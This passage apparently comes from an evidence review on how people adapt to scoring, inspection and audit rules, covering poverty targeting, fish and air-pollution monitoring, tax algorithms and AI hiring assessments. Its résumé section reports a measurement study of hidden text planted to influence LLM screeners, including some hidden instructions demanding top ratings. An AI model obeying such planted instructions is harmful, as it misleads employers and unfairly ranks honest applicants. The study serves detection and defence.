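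The researchers first examined answers to a separate national survey of about 300,000 households, which does not affect benefits. In March 2016, reported ownership of flat-screen televisions was 1.7 percentage points lower in provinces where the census had asked about them. Only 11% of households reported owning one, so this was a fall of about 15%. Reports of rooms, toilets and SIM cards did not change. By March 2017, the effect on televisions had largely disappeared.

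The 2016 result is fairly strong, though it depends somewhat on the analysis. It holds after a correction for testing four assets at once, but not in a simpler analysis that does not account for earlier differences between districts.

To find out whether people had bought fewer televisions, the researchers obtained sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90% of the market. Sales did not fall in the provinces with the television question. A real 15% drop in ownership that quickly would have required sales to fall by 61%, and the researchers' preferred estimate rules out a fall of more than about 4%. They conclude that at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership came from false reports. Phone companies' records also showed no significant fall in SIM cards, although those estimates are much less precise. The researchers had no comparable independent records for rooms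 and toilets.

Families therefore seem to have hidden televisions they owned, even from interviewers whose survey could not affect their benefits. Governments usually build proxy means tests from household surveys. If people give false answers in those surveys too, the responses a developer holds back for testing will contain the same false answers. The formula could then look more accurate than it is at recognising who owns what, and the developer would need another source, such as sales records, to notice.

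Households can easily hide a television under a cloth, but an interviewer walking through the house will see the rooms and the toilet. Televisions were also a plausible sign of wealth. Banerjee and colleagues added each asset to a version of the government's formula and found that falsely denying owning a television could raise many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 for lying about one of the other assets. Households did not know these figures but may have guessed that televisions mattered most. SIM cards are just as easy to hide, but the average household had two, so owning one hardly suggested wealth. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is speculative.

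### Work may respond more than shopping

A household might give up more than a television to stay eligible. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) describes research on Indonesian cash transfers in 2005, 2008 and 2013. In the year after the later programmes, formal employment fell by around 8% and total employment by about 2%. Recipients were less likely to take a formal job, though they did not leave formal jobs in unusual numbers.

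Pritadrajati suggests that recipients feared losing future benefits, because later programmes used employment status and occupation to rank households, and a formal job makes income more visible to the government. The transfers did not shrink as earnings rose, which makes this explanation more plausible, but the study does not measure what recipients believed. The effects were small and short-lived. If this explanation is right, a secret formula can still change behaviour when people have a rough idea of what it rewards. In Uruguay, where eligibility depended openly on registered earnings, formal employment also fell.

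### Does every published rule get gamed?

The two countries differed in several ways that affect how easily people can game a score.

| | Colombia after 1997 | Indonesia in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the formula | Municipal officials had the exact formula | Households knew the questions, but only a few staff in Jakarta knew the formula |
| Who entered the data | Municipalities run by elected mayors | Provincial offices of the national statistics agency |
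| What people could gain | Health insurance for families, votes for politicians | Cash transfers and health insurance for families |
| Ease of checking | Staff who should have caught false answers could be involved themselves | Interviewers could see rooms and toilets, but not a hidden television or phone |

Colombia's poverty score was gamed soon after people could read the rule, but the Indonesian experiment shows that telling people what a rule measures does not always have that effect. Families in Indonesia knew all the questions, but the researchers found false reports about only one of four assets, no fall in purchases, and little sign of the false reports a year later. Because Indonesia did not publish the formula, the experiment cannot show what families would have done if they had known the exact weights and cut-off. In Nairobi, participants gamed the rules much more effectively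 once they could see the formula.

The Colombian case also doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the formula. Every municipality received it at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. The officials who received it also controlled the data and could change thousands of records, whereas a family could change only its own. The European loan officers who retried applications just short of the cut-off had a similar advantage. The cases suggest that operators should worry about who can alter the inputs at least as much as about who can read the rule.

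Keeping the formula secret did not fully solve Colombia's problem. The second Census of the Poor, which began in 2003, used a new questionnaire and a secret formula. The government also limited interviews before elections in some municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found manipulation by individuals in the new census. Checking people's answers may help more. *Threats, Pledges, And Asset Misreporting* describes an experiment with 599 Indonesian benefit applicants who reported their own assets. A warning that officials might verify the answers made people less likely to leave assets out, while a pledge of honesty had no significant effect.

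### Machine-learned targeting and repeated use

Governments can now use more flexible models and new data, such as phone records. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that the gains from more flexible methods are often modest. Pritadrajati reports that in rural Togo, a pandemic programme using phone records and satellite images identified 47% of poor people, compared with 33% for a method based on location alone. In Bangladesh, phone records identified 32% of the poorest households, compared with 52% for a proxy means test. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) also found proxy means tests the most accurate method in its comparison across the two countries.

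These figures show how well each method finds poor people at one point in time, not what happens when a programme repeatedly selects people by phone use. Pritadrajati writes that "little is known" about how households respond to algorithmic eligibility decisions. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), which designs transfers with statistical learning, cites the Indonesian experiment as finding little distortion of consumption. That is a fair summary of the television sales, but it does not show how people would adapt their work or phone use over several rounds.

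Complaints will not reveal much of this adaptation, because a family that gets benefits by hiding a television has no reason to complain. *Getting social assistance targeting right* (Maharda, 2026) discusses recent complaints from Indonesian households misclassified by the current data system.

Accuracy can fall without any gaming. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock measured how proxy means tests lose accuracy over time, using general surveys that did not decide who received benefits. For a programme covering 30% of households, the error rate rose by about 1.7 percentage points a year, mostly because households' circumstances changed after the interview. Over five years, this could raise the error rate from 37% to about 46%. They recommend that most programmes update both the household data and the model every one to three years, instead of the usual five to eight. They weigh the cost of surveys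 against targeting errors, but do not account for adaptation. More frequent updates would let a new job or purchase affect a family's benefits sooner, which, as Pritadrajati points out, may give people more reason to change their behaviour.

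## Inspection, emissions and tax-audit rules

A poverty score applies to every household an interviewer visits, but inspectors and tax auditors can check only a small share of the people they oversee. They therefore need a rule for deciding when, where or whom to check. People can adapt to this rule as well as to the law itself. For example, a trader who knows when the inspector will come can obey the law only on that day.

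### Predictable and random checks

Suppose a trader can gain $20 a day, six days a week, by selling something illegal. An inspector comes once a week and always notices if it is on sale. If the visit is always on a Tuesday, the trader sells it on the other five days. The inspector's records then show perfect compliance, but they are accurate only for Tuesdays.

Now suppose that each morning there is a one-in-six chance of a visit, whatever happened on earlier days. With a fine of $200, selling costs the trader an average of $33 a day, which is more than the $20 gain, so it no longer pays on any day. (Choosing one random day per week works less well, because after a visit on Wednesday the trader knows that the rest of the week is safe.)

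A $60 fine costs the trader only $10 a day on average, so the trader sells every day despite the random checks, whereas fixed visits would have stopped the Tuesday sales. Random checks still give the inspector more representative records than fixed visits, even when the fine is too low to deter anyone, because every visit finds illegal goods. This holds as long as the trader cannot disguise the goods when the inspector arrives.

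### Fish inspections in Chile

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes an experiment with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. Consumers buy most hake at outdoor markets. The same group of vendors, called a circuit, moves between several markets on fixed days of the week. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

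The experiment covered 106 circuits, and inspectors visited 83 of them. The researchers randomly assigned 39 of these to a consistent schedule, such as the same weekdays at 9 a.m., and 44 to visits on days that varied from week to week. They also randomly assigned 49 of the 83 circuits to one visit a week and the other 34 to more, usually two. Separately, some areas received letters, flyers and posters asking consumers to respect the ban.

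The researchers sent 29 people posing as ordinary customers to find out what vendors did when no inspector was present. These mystery shoppers asked for hake even if none was on display, and they did not know which markets the inspectors were visiting. The inspectors were unaware of the study. Sales also fell in markets with neither inspections nor a campaign, so the table shows the additional fall in the share of stalls selling hake in any form.

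| Type of inspection | Additional fall, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Unpredictable schedule | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| More than one visit a week | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| One visit a week | 16.2 | 9.0 |

Unpredictable visits worked better than predictable ones, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). The evidence that frequent visits worked less well is much weaker (p = 0.280).

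Vendors adapted partly by moving their illegal sales. In the second half of the month, the same vendor was more likely to sell hake at a market that inspectors had not visited than at one they had. This fits the example of the Tuesday visits, but the fisheries service chose which markets to visit within each circuit, partly for practical reasons, so the comparison is not randomised.

Vendors also learned how to avoid fines during inspections. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. This was also illegal, but inspectors were much less likely to fine vendors who said it. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" hake than stalls with one, and many vendors told the mystery shoppers that it was fresh.

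These tricks were rare at the start of the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of them, and after a fourth visit almost all did. Most vendors had stopped selling hake by then, so over the whole period after inspections began, only 7.2% of vendors in inspected circuits sold "frozen" hake and 3.2% sold hidden hake. The shoppers found neither trick in markets more than 10 km from any inspected market.

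The tricks also made the inspections look more effective than they were. Open sales of fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points more in markets with inspections alone than in markets with neither inspections nor a consumer campaign. When hidden and "frozen" fish are included, the difference shrinks to 13.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An official who counted only the fish on display would have overestimated the benefit to the hake population.

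Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model in which each visit leads the vendor to expect more visits, which discourages selling, but also teaches the vendor what inspectors overlook. In their simulations, selling hake brings an average gain of 1 and a fine costs 18. A vendor who sells openly stops once the perceived chance of a visit on a given day exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6%. Hiding the fish costs 0.1 and, once the vendor has learned to do it well, prevents 70% of fines. That vendor keeps selling until the perceived chance exceeds (1 − 0.1)/(18 × 0.3), or about 16.7%.

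Vendors' learning could explain why more visits might backfire. Stalls visited once a week and stalls visited more often behaved similarly at first, but by the end of the month the stalls visited more often were selling more of the banned product. In the model, frequent visits work less well than weekly ones for a while, then better again once vendors have nothing left to learn. A one-month ban is too short to test that, and the tests of learning were not part of the study's original plan.

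The consumer campaign alone reduced sales of hake in any form by 13.1 points. Vendors in those areas did not hide or "freeze" fish, because customers who did not want hake would not buy it either way. The campaign was almost as cost-effective as inspections, and the government later expanded it.

### Air monitors with a published calendar

American counties must keep fine particles in the air below national limits. Counties that fail face costly restrictions on factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects. Many monitoring sites measure particles only once every six days, because this costs about half as much as measuring daily. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the measurement dates for the whole next year.

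*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) uses satellite images to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. The satellite measures particles indirectly, through their effect on sunlight, and passes over at about 10:30 every morning, whether or not the ground monitor is running. Weather and traffic have no six-day cycle, so average pollution should have been about the same on monitored and unmonitored days.

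Near sites that monitored the air every sixth day, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It was flat across the five unmonitored days and dipped on the sixth. Zou found no such dip near sites that monitored every day. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap was about 2.1% while they operated and disappeared after they closed, although other sites kept the same schedule. The monitoring therefore very likely caused the dip.

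The average conceals larger responses when a county was in danger of breaking the limit. If the previous month's fine-particle level had exceeded the annual standard of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the gap was more than 7%. When pollution was far below the standard, there was no gap. Suppose a county's monitors record exactly 15 while the air on the other five days is 7% worse. The true average is then nearly 15.9, so the county breaks a limit that it appears to meet. (The satellite measures the whole column of air, so the percentage near the ground may differ.)

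Local governments seem to have been involved. On days with bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that officials were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That is only about 100 extra warnings, but it is unusually direct evidence of who was responding. Counties with many wood-product factories were also more likely to have large gaps. These factories typically run at about 60% of capacity, so they can postpone a day's production more easily than a coal plant that runs around the clock.

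Zou points out two difficulties with switching to a random calendar. Staff have to collect filters and send them to a laboratory, which is hard to organise at short notice. If the EPA drew up the random dates in advance and told only local agencies, those agencies might pass them on to polluters. More frequent measurement looked promising, because the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant at sites that measured every third day. However, Zou could still detect a response at those sites that were far from any daily monitor.

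This is compatible with the Chilean finding that extra visits may have helped vendors, because the two kinds of check differ in what people can learn from them. The air-monitoring dates were public from the start, so adding dates revealed no new weakness and left fewer days on which to pollute unobserved. In Chile, each visit showed vendors where inspectors looked and which excuses they accepted.

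Even continuous measurement can fail if the people responsible for the result also control the equipment. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied a monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of shutting down during a 2013 traffic jam. The monitor collected 33% fewer samples on pollution-alert days. The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Like the Colombian officials who altered poverty scores, a monitor's operators can change the record without changing the conditions it describes.

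### Volkswagen's laboratory tests

Regulators traditionally certified new cars in a laboratory by running them on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The fixed sequence allowed regulators to compare models, but it also made the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen adapted by equipping diesel cars with software that recognised the test and kept emissions within the standard only while it lasted. On the road, the same cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

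Road tests exposed the difference. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary traffic, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so it could be met in normal driving. Zou lists this study among the rare cases in which researchers have compared their own measurements with a regulator's.

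The study did not show why the results differed, and more laboratory tests of the same kind would have produced more passes. California and federal regulators spent more than a year questioning Volkswagen and retesting cars before the company admitted to installing the software in September 2015. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

The EPA told manufacturers that month that it might test cars under any conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. The European Union had been preparing a road test before the scandal, and made one compulsory for new car models from September 2017, in addition to the laboratory test. Traffic, temperature and route vary on the road, which makes the test harder for manufacturers to prepare for but the results less precise. Partly because of this imprecision, the EU at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for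 nitrogen oxides on the road.

### Taxpayers who respond to a known rule

Tax authorities often decide how closely to watch a firm based on its size, which the firm may report itself. Delhi once used a firm's reported turnover to decide how often it had to file value-added tax (VAT) returns. In *Red Tape*, Luksic and Mittal (2019) found that firms clustered below every threshold, much as Colombian families did at the cut-off for benefits. The firms could have sold less or underreported their sales. The damage was probably limited because, according to Mittal's summary of the study, more frequent filing was not associated with more VAT collected.

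Firms that commit fraud can use thresholds in the same way. In Ecuador, "ghost" firms sell invoices for goods that don't exist, so that their clients can report higher costs and pay less tax. Any payment of $5,000 or more has to go through the formal financial system, where it leaves a trace. *Ghosting the tax authority*, by Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, found that clients' transactions with ghosts were far more likely to be just under $5,000 than their transactions with regular firms. The ghost transactions were also concentrated at the end of the tax year, when a firm can work out how much false cost it needs.

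When an evaluator gets better information about one feature, people may misreport another instead. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a study in which Ecuador's tax authority obtained better data on firms' revenues. Firms reported more revenue to match the data, but they also reported higher costs, and their total tax payments did not change. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of reported revenue would have seen a great improvement.

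### A model for finding bogus firms in India

VAT fraud in India works in a similar way. A firm pays tax on its sales but can subtract the tax on its purchases. At a rate of 10%, a firm with sales of 1,000 and purchases of 600 owes 40. If it buys fake invoices for another 300, it owes only 10. The seller of the invoices is a firm that exists only on paper. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning*, a 2019 slide deck by Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, cites media estimates that such firms cost Delhi about $300 million a year. Officials traditionally find them by checking records by hand and making occasional visits, according to ICTD's *Improving state taxation capacity using administrative data*, which describes plans for a machine-learning tool in the state of Punjab.

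The same three researchers had trained a model on Delhi's tax returns to predict which firms were bogus. *Who's bogus* (2018), their paper on the model, explains why past records make a poor test. Officials know that the firms they have caught are bogus, but a firm they have not caught may be either genuine or undetected. If a model flags 100 uncaught firms and 75 of them are bogus, a test that treats every uncaught firm as genuine will count all 100 as mistakes. The records can also make a model look better than it is, because the bogus firms in them are the kinds that officials already knew how to find.

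Inspectors can resolve this by visiting the flagged firms. Mahajan and colleagues expected at least 75% of the 400 most suspicious firms in Delhi to be bogus. *Is Model Accuracy Enough* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later field trial that used such a model to choose firms for inspection in an Indian state. The researchers left a random group of suspicious firms uninspected to see what would have happened without inspections.

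The model identified non-existent firms accurately both in tests on past data and in the field. But the inspections did not significantly increase the number of fraudulent registrations that the tax department cancelled or the amount of tax it recovered. Barwahwala and colleagues studied the department's procedures and attribute this to selection bias, which arises when the cases studied are not a fair sample, and to difficulty fitting the model into existing administrative systems.

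If the people behind bogus firms had adapted by making their returns look normal, inspectors would have found more genuine businesses among the firms that the model flagged. Instead, inspectors found that the flagged firms did not exist, and the benefit was lost later in the process. The trial is therefore evidence of a failure inside the tax office. It is weaker evidence of how well the model would work after several years, because people who sell fake invoices presumably need time to learn what triggers an inspection, and can then register new firms that look different.

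### Audits that inspectors did not carry out in Senegal

Tax inspectors in Senegal chose all the firms to audit until 2017, according to *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers then ran an experiment in which inspectors chose half of the annual audit programme and an algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm was a transparent risk score, not a machine-learned model.

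*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out audits chosen by the score than those they chose themselves, and that the score's audits detected 47% less evasion. The score's audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have only moderately increased the evasion detected. They attribute the results to inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the available data.

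The size of the difference is uncertain because successive versions of the study give different results. In a 2024 abstract, Brockmeyer reports that both kinds of audit detected similar amounts of evasion, but those chosen by the algorithm were faster and needed fewer staff. An earlier abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* by Bachas and colleagues gives a gap in detected evasion of 89% instead of 47%. The 47% figure also appears in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), and World Bank analysts checked that the package's code reproduces the results. In every version, inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits.

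According to the 2024 abstract, observable differences between the cases do not explain the gap. Inspectors may have known something about the firms that was not in the data, or they may have preferred the cases they had picked themselves. Either way, taxpayers could not have caused the gap by gaming the score unless inspectors noticed and dropped their cases. A back-test would have missed the problem because it assumes that inspectors carry out every audit the algorithm recommends.

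Gradual resistance inside an organisation can look like adaptation by the people it monitors. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention a scheme to penalise delinquent nurses. It worked at first but became completely ineffective within 18 months because health officials undermined it. An operator who saw only the falling results might have concluded that the nurses had found a way around the monitoring.

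Algorithms did better at a simpler task in the same country, valuing property for tax. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) found in *Discretion versus algorithms* that algorithms valued property in Dakar more accurately than officials using their own discretion. The researchers attribute this to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with owners. A World Bank article on the experiment describes two versions of the algorithm. In 48 randomly chosen neighbourhoods, officials recorded 18 visible traits of each property, such as whether it had a balcony, and the algorithm combined these with the property's location and its built area from satellite data. The other version used only location and built area. It is much harder to hide a building from a satellite than to leave sales out of a firm's accounts. An official could still record a false trait in the first version, but not in the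 second.

### What past audits can show

A tax authority learns the true position only for returns that it audits, just as lenders learn about repayment only from the applicants they accept. Battaglini and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. If auditors chose some returns because of a tip from a former employee, those returns probably involve more evasion than others with the same recorded features. A model trained on them will overestimate evasion among firms that nobody has reported. Battaglini and colleagues also point out that tax authorities may have aims other than revenue, such as treating different kinds of taxpayer fairly, so a selection rule that recovers less money is not necessarily worse.

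Random audits solve the selection problem, because taxpayers with and without tips against them have the same chance of an audit. *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) uses data from years when Pakistan chose its income-tax audits completely at random. For each taxpayer, its method estimates how much money an audit would recover immediately, how it would change the tax they pay in later years, and what it would cost to carry out. The second estimate captures one way people may respond to an audit, which is to report more honestly afterward.

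Lacoste and Farooq then compared their algorithm's choices with the authority's actual choices in years that they had not used to build it. No taxpayer in those years faced the algorithm, so the comparison, like any held-out test, does not measure how taxpayers would adapt to it. For example, a firm that had never been audited might start to copy the returns of firms that the algorithm does not select.

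## Job applicants assessed by AI

Job applicants often know even less about the decision rule than the firms that tax authorities audit. Laws in Illinois, New York City and the European Union now require employers to disclose that they use AI to assess people. But applicants who know that AI will judge their interview seldom learn which answers score well, so they have to guess.

### Presenting oneself to an AI evaluator

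*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In the basic design, the researchers told some people that an AI would assess them and others that a human would, then compared how they described themselves. Those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

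In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how they would approach an unspecified task, on scales from 1 to 7. Their average rating for an analytical approach was 6.00 if they expected an AI to assess them and 5.59 if they expected a person to. For an intuitive approach, the averages were 4.20 and 4.82. Both differences are a little over 0.4 standard deviations. A second experiment, which began with a representative American sample and had 1,166 participants at its main stage, found a smaller effect of 0.30 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the AI group will sound more analytical than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

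The second experiment also tested whether the effect depended on any of more than a dozen traits, including knowledge of AI, personality and experience with job applications. Only age made a statistically significant difference, with a stronger effect among younger people. With so many traits examined, the age difference could easily be due to chance.

Nothing depended on the answers to an imaginary application, so the researchers also ran experiments in which a good result earned people a place in a research pool. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to between 10 (the top four places) and 26 (the bottom four), so a lower total means that people described themselves as more analytical. The table shows the median total for each group.

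| Experiment | Expected a human | Expected an AI | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | 18 | 16 | – |
| Third group questions its beliefs about the AI | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Third group considers how the AI might value intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Third group expects an AI first, then a human decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

A two-point difference is equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places. The effect is small, but it appeared in all four experiments.

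The evidence from real hiring is weaker. The researchers advertised an event-planning job on the freelancing platform Upwork and asked applicants to rate themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor and 4.02 when it mentioned a human one (p = 0.042). However, there were only 278 applicants, and the researchers could not guarantee that the two groups were comparable. They also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based test. Those who suspected that an algorithm was assessing them were slightly more likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour (correlation 0.12).

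### Responding to what the evaluator seems to want

Participants assumed that the AI favored analytical people, although nobody had told them so. In the college experiment, they rated the assessor's emphasis on analytical qualities at 5.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.19 for the human.

Two of the experiments in the table tested whether this belief causes the effect. In one, the third group had to write down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. Their self-portraits were then about as analytical as those of people who expected a human. In the other, the third group read that it is a misjudgment to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition, and was asked for a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on them. This group presented itself as even less analytical than people who expected a human. Some participants may have just followed the suggestion in the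 instructions, but they were still responding to an idea about the evaluator, because the evaluator had not changed.

This is a problem for strategic classification, because people respond to the gain they expect, which may differ from the real gain. Suppose a hospital uses AI to assess the warmth of nursing applicants. A developer who knows the true decision rule, and exactly how hard it is for applicants to change their answers, will predict that they exaggerate their warmth, but the experiments suggest that many would play it down. Similarly, participants in Nairobi who could not see the payment formula often changed their phone use in the wrong direction.

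Beliefs may also change faster than costs. If a few sentences of instructions can remove the effect, a news story or a reworded invitation might change it. A developer running a trial before launch should therefore describe the assessor to participants in the same words real applicants will read. This includes any mention of human involvement, because people who expected an AI assessment followed by a human decision fell between the other two groups.

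### Who would pass a cut-off

In another experiment, 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. The researchers randomly chose which assessor to mention each time, and in the first round they didn't mention an assessment to some people. In that round, people's average rating of how analytical they were was 5.42 when no assessment was mentioned, 5.60 when they were told of a human assessor and 5.85 when they were told of an AI. If the first figure is closest to how people normally see themselves, mentioning an AI assessor shifted the average more than twice as far from it as mentioning a human one.

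Goergen and colleagues then imagined an employer who wants people with a rating above 6. They calculated that 27% of participants would pass this cut-off only if they expected an AI to assess them. The researchers chose the cut-off themselves, and many people's ratings were close to it. Those who faced both assessors averaged 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the human. The paper reports similar patterns for other cut-offs. But some people would have crossed the cut-off anyway, because hardly anyone answers the same questions identically on two different days.

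An employer who takes the ten highest-rated applicants would choose different people only if some applicants changed how they present themselves more than others did. The experiments show that people do change their self-presentation and that this could change who passes, but the experiments did not measure whether the people selected would be worse at the job.

### Exaggeration in recorded interviews

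Applicants who don't know what an evaluator rewards may also try a mix of tactics. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes research with hundreds of online job seekers who recorded answers to standard interview questions. They reported considerably more exaggeration and deceptive embellishment if they knew an AI would evaluate the video than if they expected a person, and an analysis of the recordings confirmed this. When asked whether embellishing was ethical, participants said they had to do it to perform well in an unpredictable environment.

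The commercial AI system in the study scored applicants who exaggerated their qualifications as highly as those who described the same qualifications honestly. Human raters who watched the videos generally marked the exaggerators down and gave their highest ratings to people who seemed more authentic. So the switch from human to AI assessment encouraged exaggeration and removed the penalty for it. Interviews from before the switch would have contained less exaggeration, so a test on them could have missed much of the problem.

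However, human raters are not a reliable safeguard. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* notes that people detect this kind of deception with limited accuracy. The raters in the University of Georgia research may have done well because some of the embellishment was obvious.

The same researchers reduced the exaggeration by telling one group that the AI would look at their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate their teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. This group behaved as authentically as people who expected a human reviewer.

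This seems compatible with the evidence from Nairobi and Colombia, where gaming increased once people could see the formula. The interviewees learned only the criteria, not the weights or the cut-off, so they still could not calculate which answer would score best. They also had little time to exploit what they had learned. The explanation may have removed the need to guess without making the system much easier to game. If an employer revealed its list of keywords, applicants would presumably use them.

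In *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), Goergen and colleagues advise companies to be radically transparent about what their AI evaluates and to audit candidates' behaviour regularly to check whether applicants are becoming more alike. Such an audit could reveal a change that accuracy figures miss, because employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

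### Hidden text in résumés

Some applicants target the software directly by adding text to a résumé that it will read but a person looking at the page cannot see. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for such text in 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector flagged 2,030, about 1%.

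Most of these applicants were not giving the software orders. In the two collections that the researchers examined, 90.5% and 95.7% of the flagged résumés contained only extra professional content, such as work experience, qualifications or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Lists of skills were the most common type. Hidden instructions, such as a demand for a top rating, appeared in only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400. (Some authors of scientific papers have tried hidden instructions on AI reviewers.)

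The paper's detailed figures show that the share of résumés with hidden text peaked and then declined, although its abstract says the practice has increased noticeably over the past one to two years. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the other collection, which begins in July 2024, the share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, but the number of affected résumés kept growing because more people applied. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about such attacks explains the rise and fear of getting caught explains the fall, but they did not test either explanation.

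The practice is older than screening with language models. In 2019, applicants were already hiding skills and experience, apparently to do better in ordinary keyword searches. A developer who tests a new AI screener on résumés from that period is therefore testing it on applicants who had already adapted to earlier software.

The true share could be somewhat lower or considerably higher than 1%. After checking samples by hand, the researchers estimated that 86% of the detector's flags were correct, which would lower the figure to about 0.9%. They also checked 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared and found no hidden text, but with a sample that small, the rate among cleared résumés could still be as high as about 3%.

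The study also shows how a defence can fail when its designers expect the wrong kind of adaptation. The researchers tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. Two, designed to recognise explicit instructions, found only 7 and 5 of the 100. The third found 87, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged contained hidden text. A hidden list of skills looks normal to a program that examines only the words. The researchers' own detectors worked better because they also checked whether a person could see the text on the page.

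All these figures describe attempts to influence screening. The résumés came without any record of hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not test whether hidden text improved anyone's chances, so the study cannot show how much accuracy screening systems lost, if any.

### Cover letters after the arrival of an AI writing tool

Hidden text leaves evidence in the file, but a cover letter written with AI may look just like a careful applicant's own work. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied what happened when such letters became easy to produce on Freelancer.com, a platform where employers post short jobs and workers around the world bid for them. In April 2023, the platform gave workers with certain paid memberships a tool that wrote a letter for a particular job with one click. Employers could not see who had access to the tool or who had used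 it.

The researchers analysed 5.8 million applications made between January and September 2023 for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured how well each cover letter was tailored to the job by comparing its words with the job description's, giving more weight to unusual words. Before the tool arrived, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was associated with a 17% higher chance of getting the job. Tailoring took effort, so it could indicate that a worker had read the description and was interested or well suited.

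Workers used the tool for about 17% of all letters after its launch. Using it made a letter an estimated 1.3 standard deviations more tailored. Workers who had written the most generic letters before the launch gained the most from access, which made good and poor applicants harder to tell apart.

Employers soon relied less on the letters. On this platform, a callback means that the employer starts a private chat with the applicant. Before the launch, one standard deviation of extra tailoring was associated with an increase of about 0.5 percentage points in the chance of a callback. After the launch, that link was 51.8% weaker, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarises a worker's past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. The link between reputation score and job offers did not change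 significantly.

Workers who wrote their own letters were affected too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers apparently trusted all tailored letters less, perhaps because they could only partly tell which ones came from the tool. The link weakened by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform before, compared with 28.5% among those who had not. The shift towards reputation may also make it harder for new workers to get started, since they have no past jobs to show.

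The platform's tool may not be responsible for the whole change. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, and some workers were presumably using it or ChatGPT for their letters. Cui and colleagues could estimate the tool's effect on letters by comparing workers with and without access, but every employer was exposed to the changed market at the same time, so the 51.8% estimate comes from comparing the periods before and after the launch. The change appeared within the first month, which supports a connection with the tool, but this comparison can't fully separate the tool's effect from that of other AI writing tools spreading at the time.

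The evaluators here were human employers, who adjusted without anyone retraining them. An AI evaluator fitted to applications from early 2023 would have kept giving tailored letters the same weight until someone updated it. A held-out test on those applications would have supported that weight, because tailoring predicted who got hired at the time.

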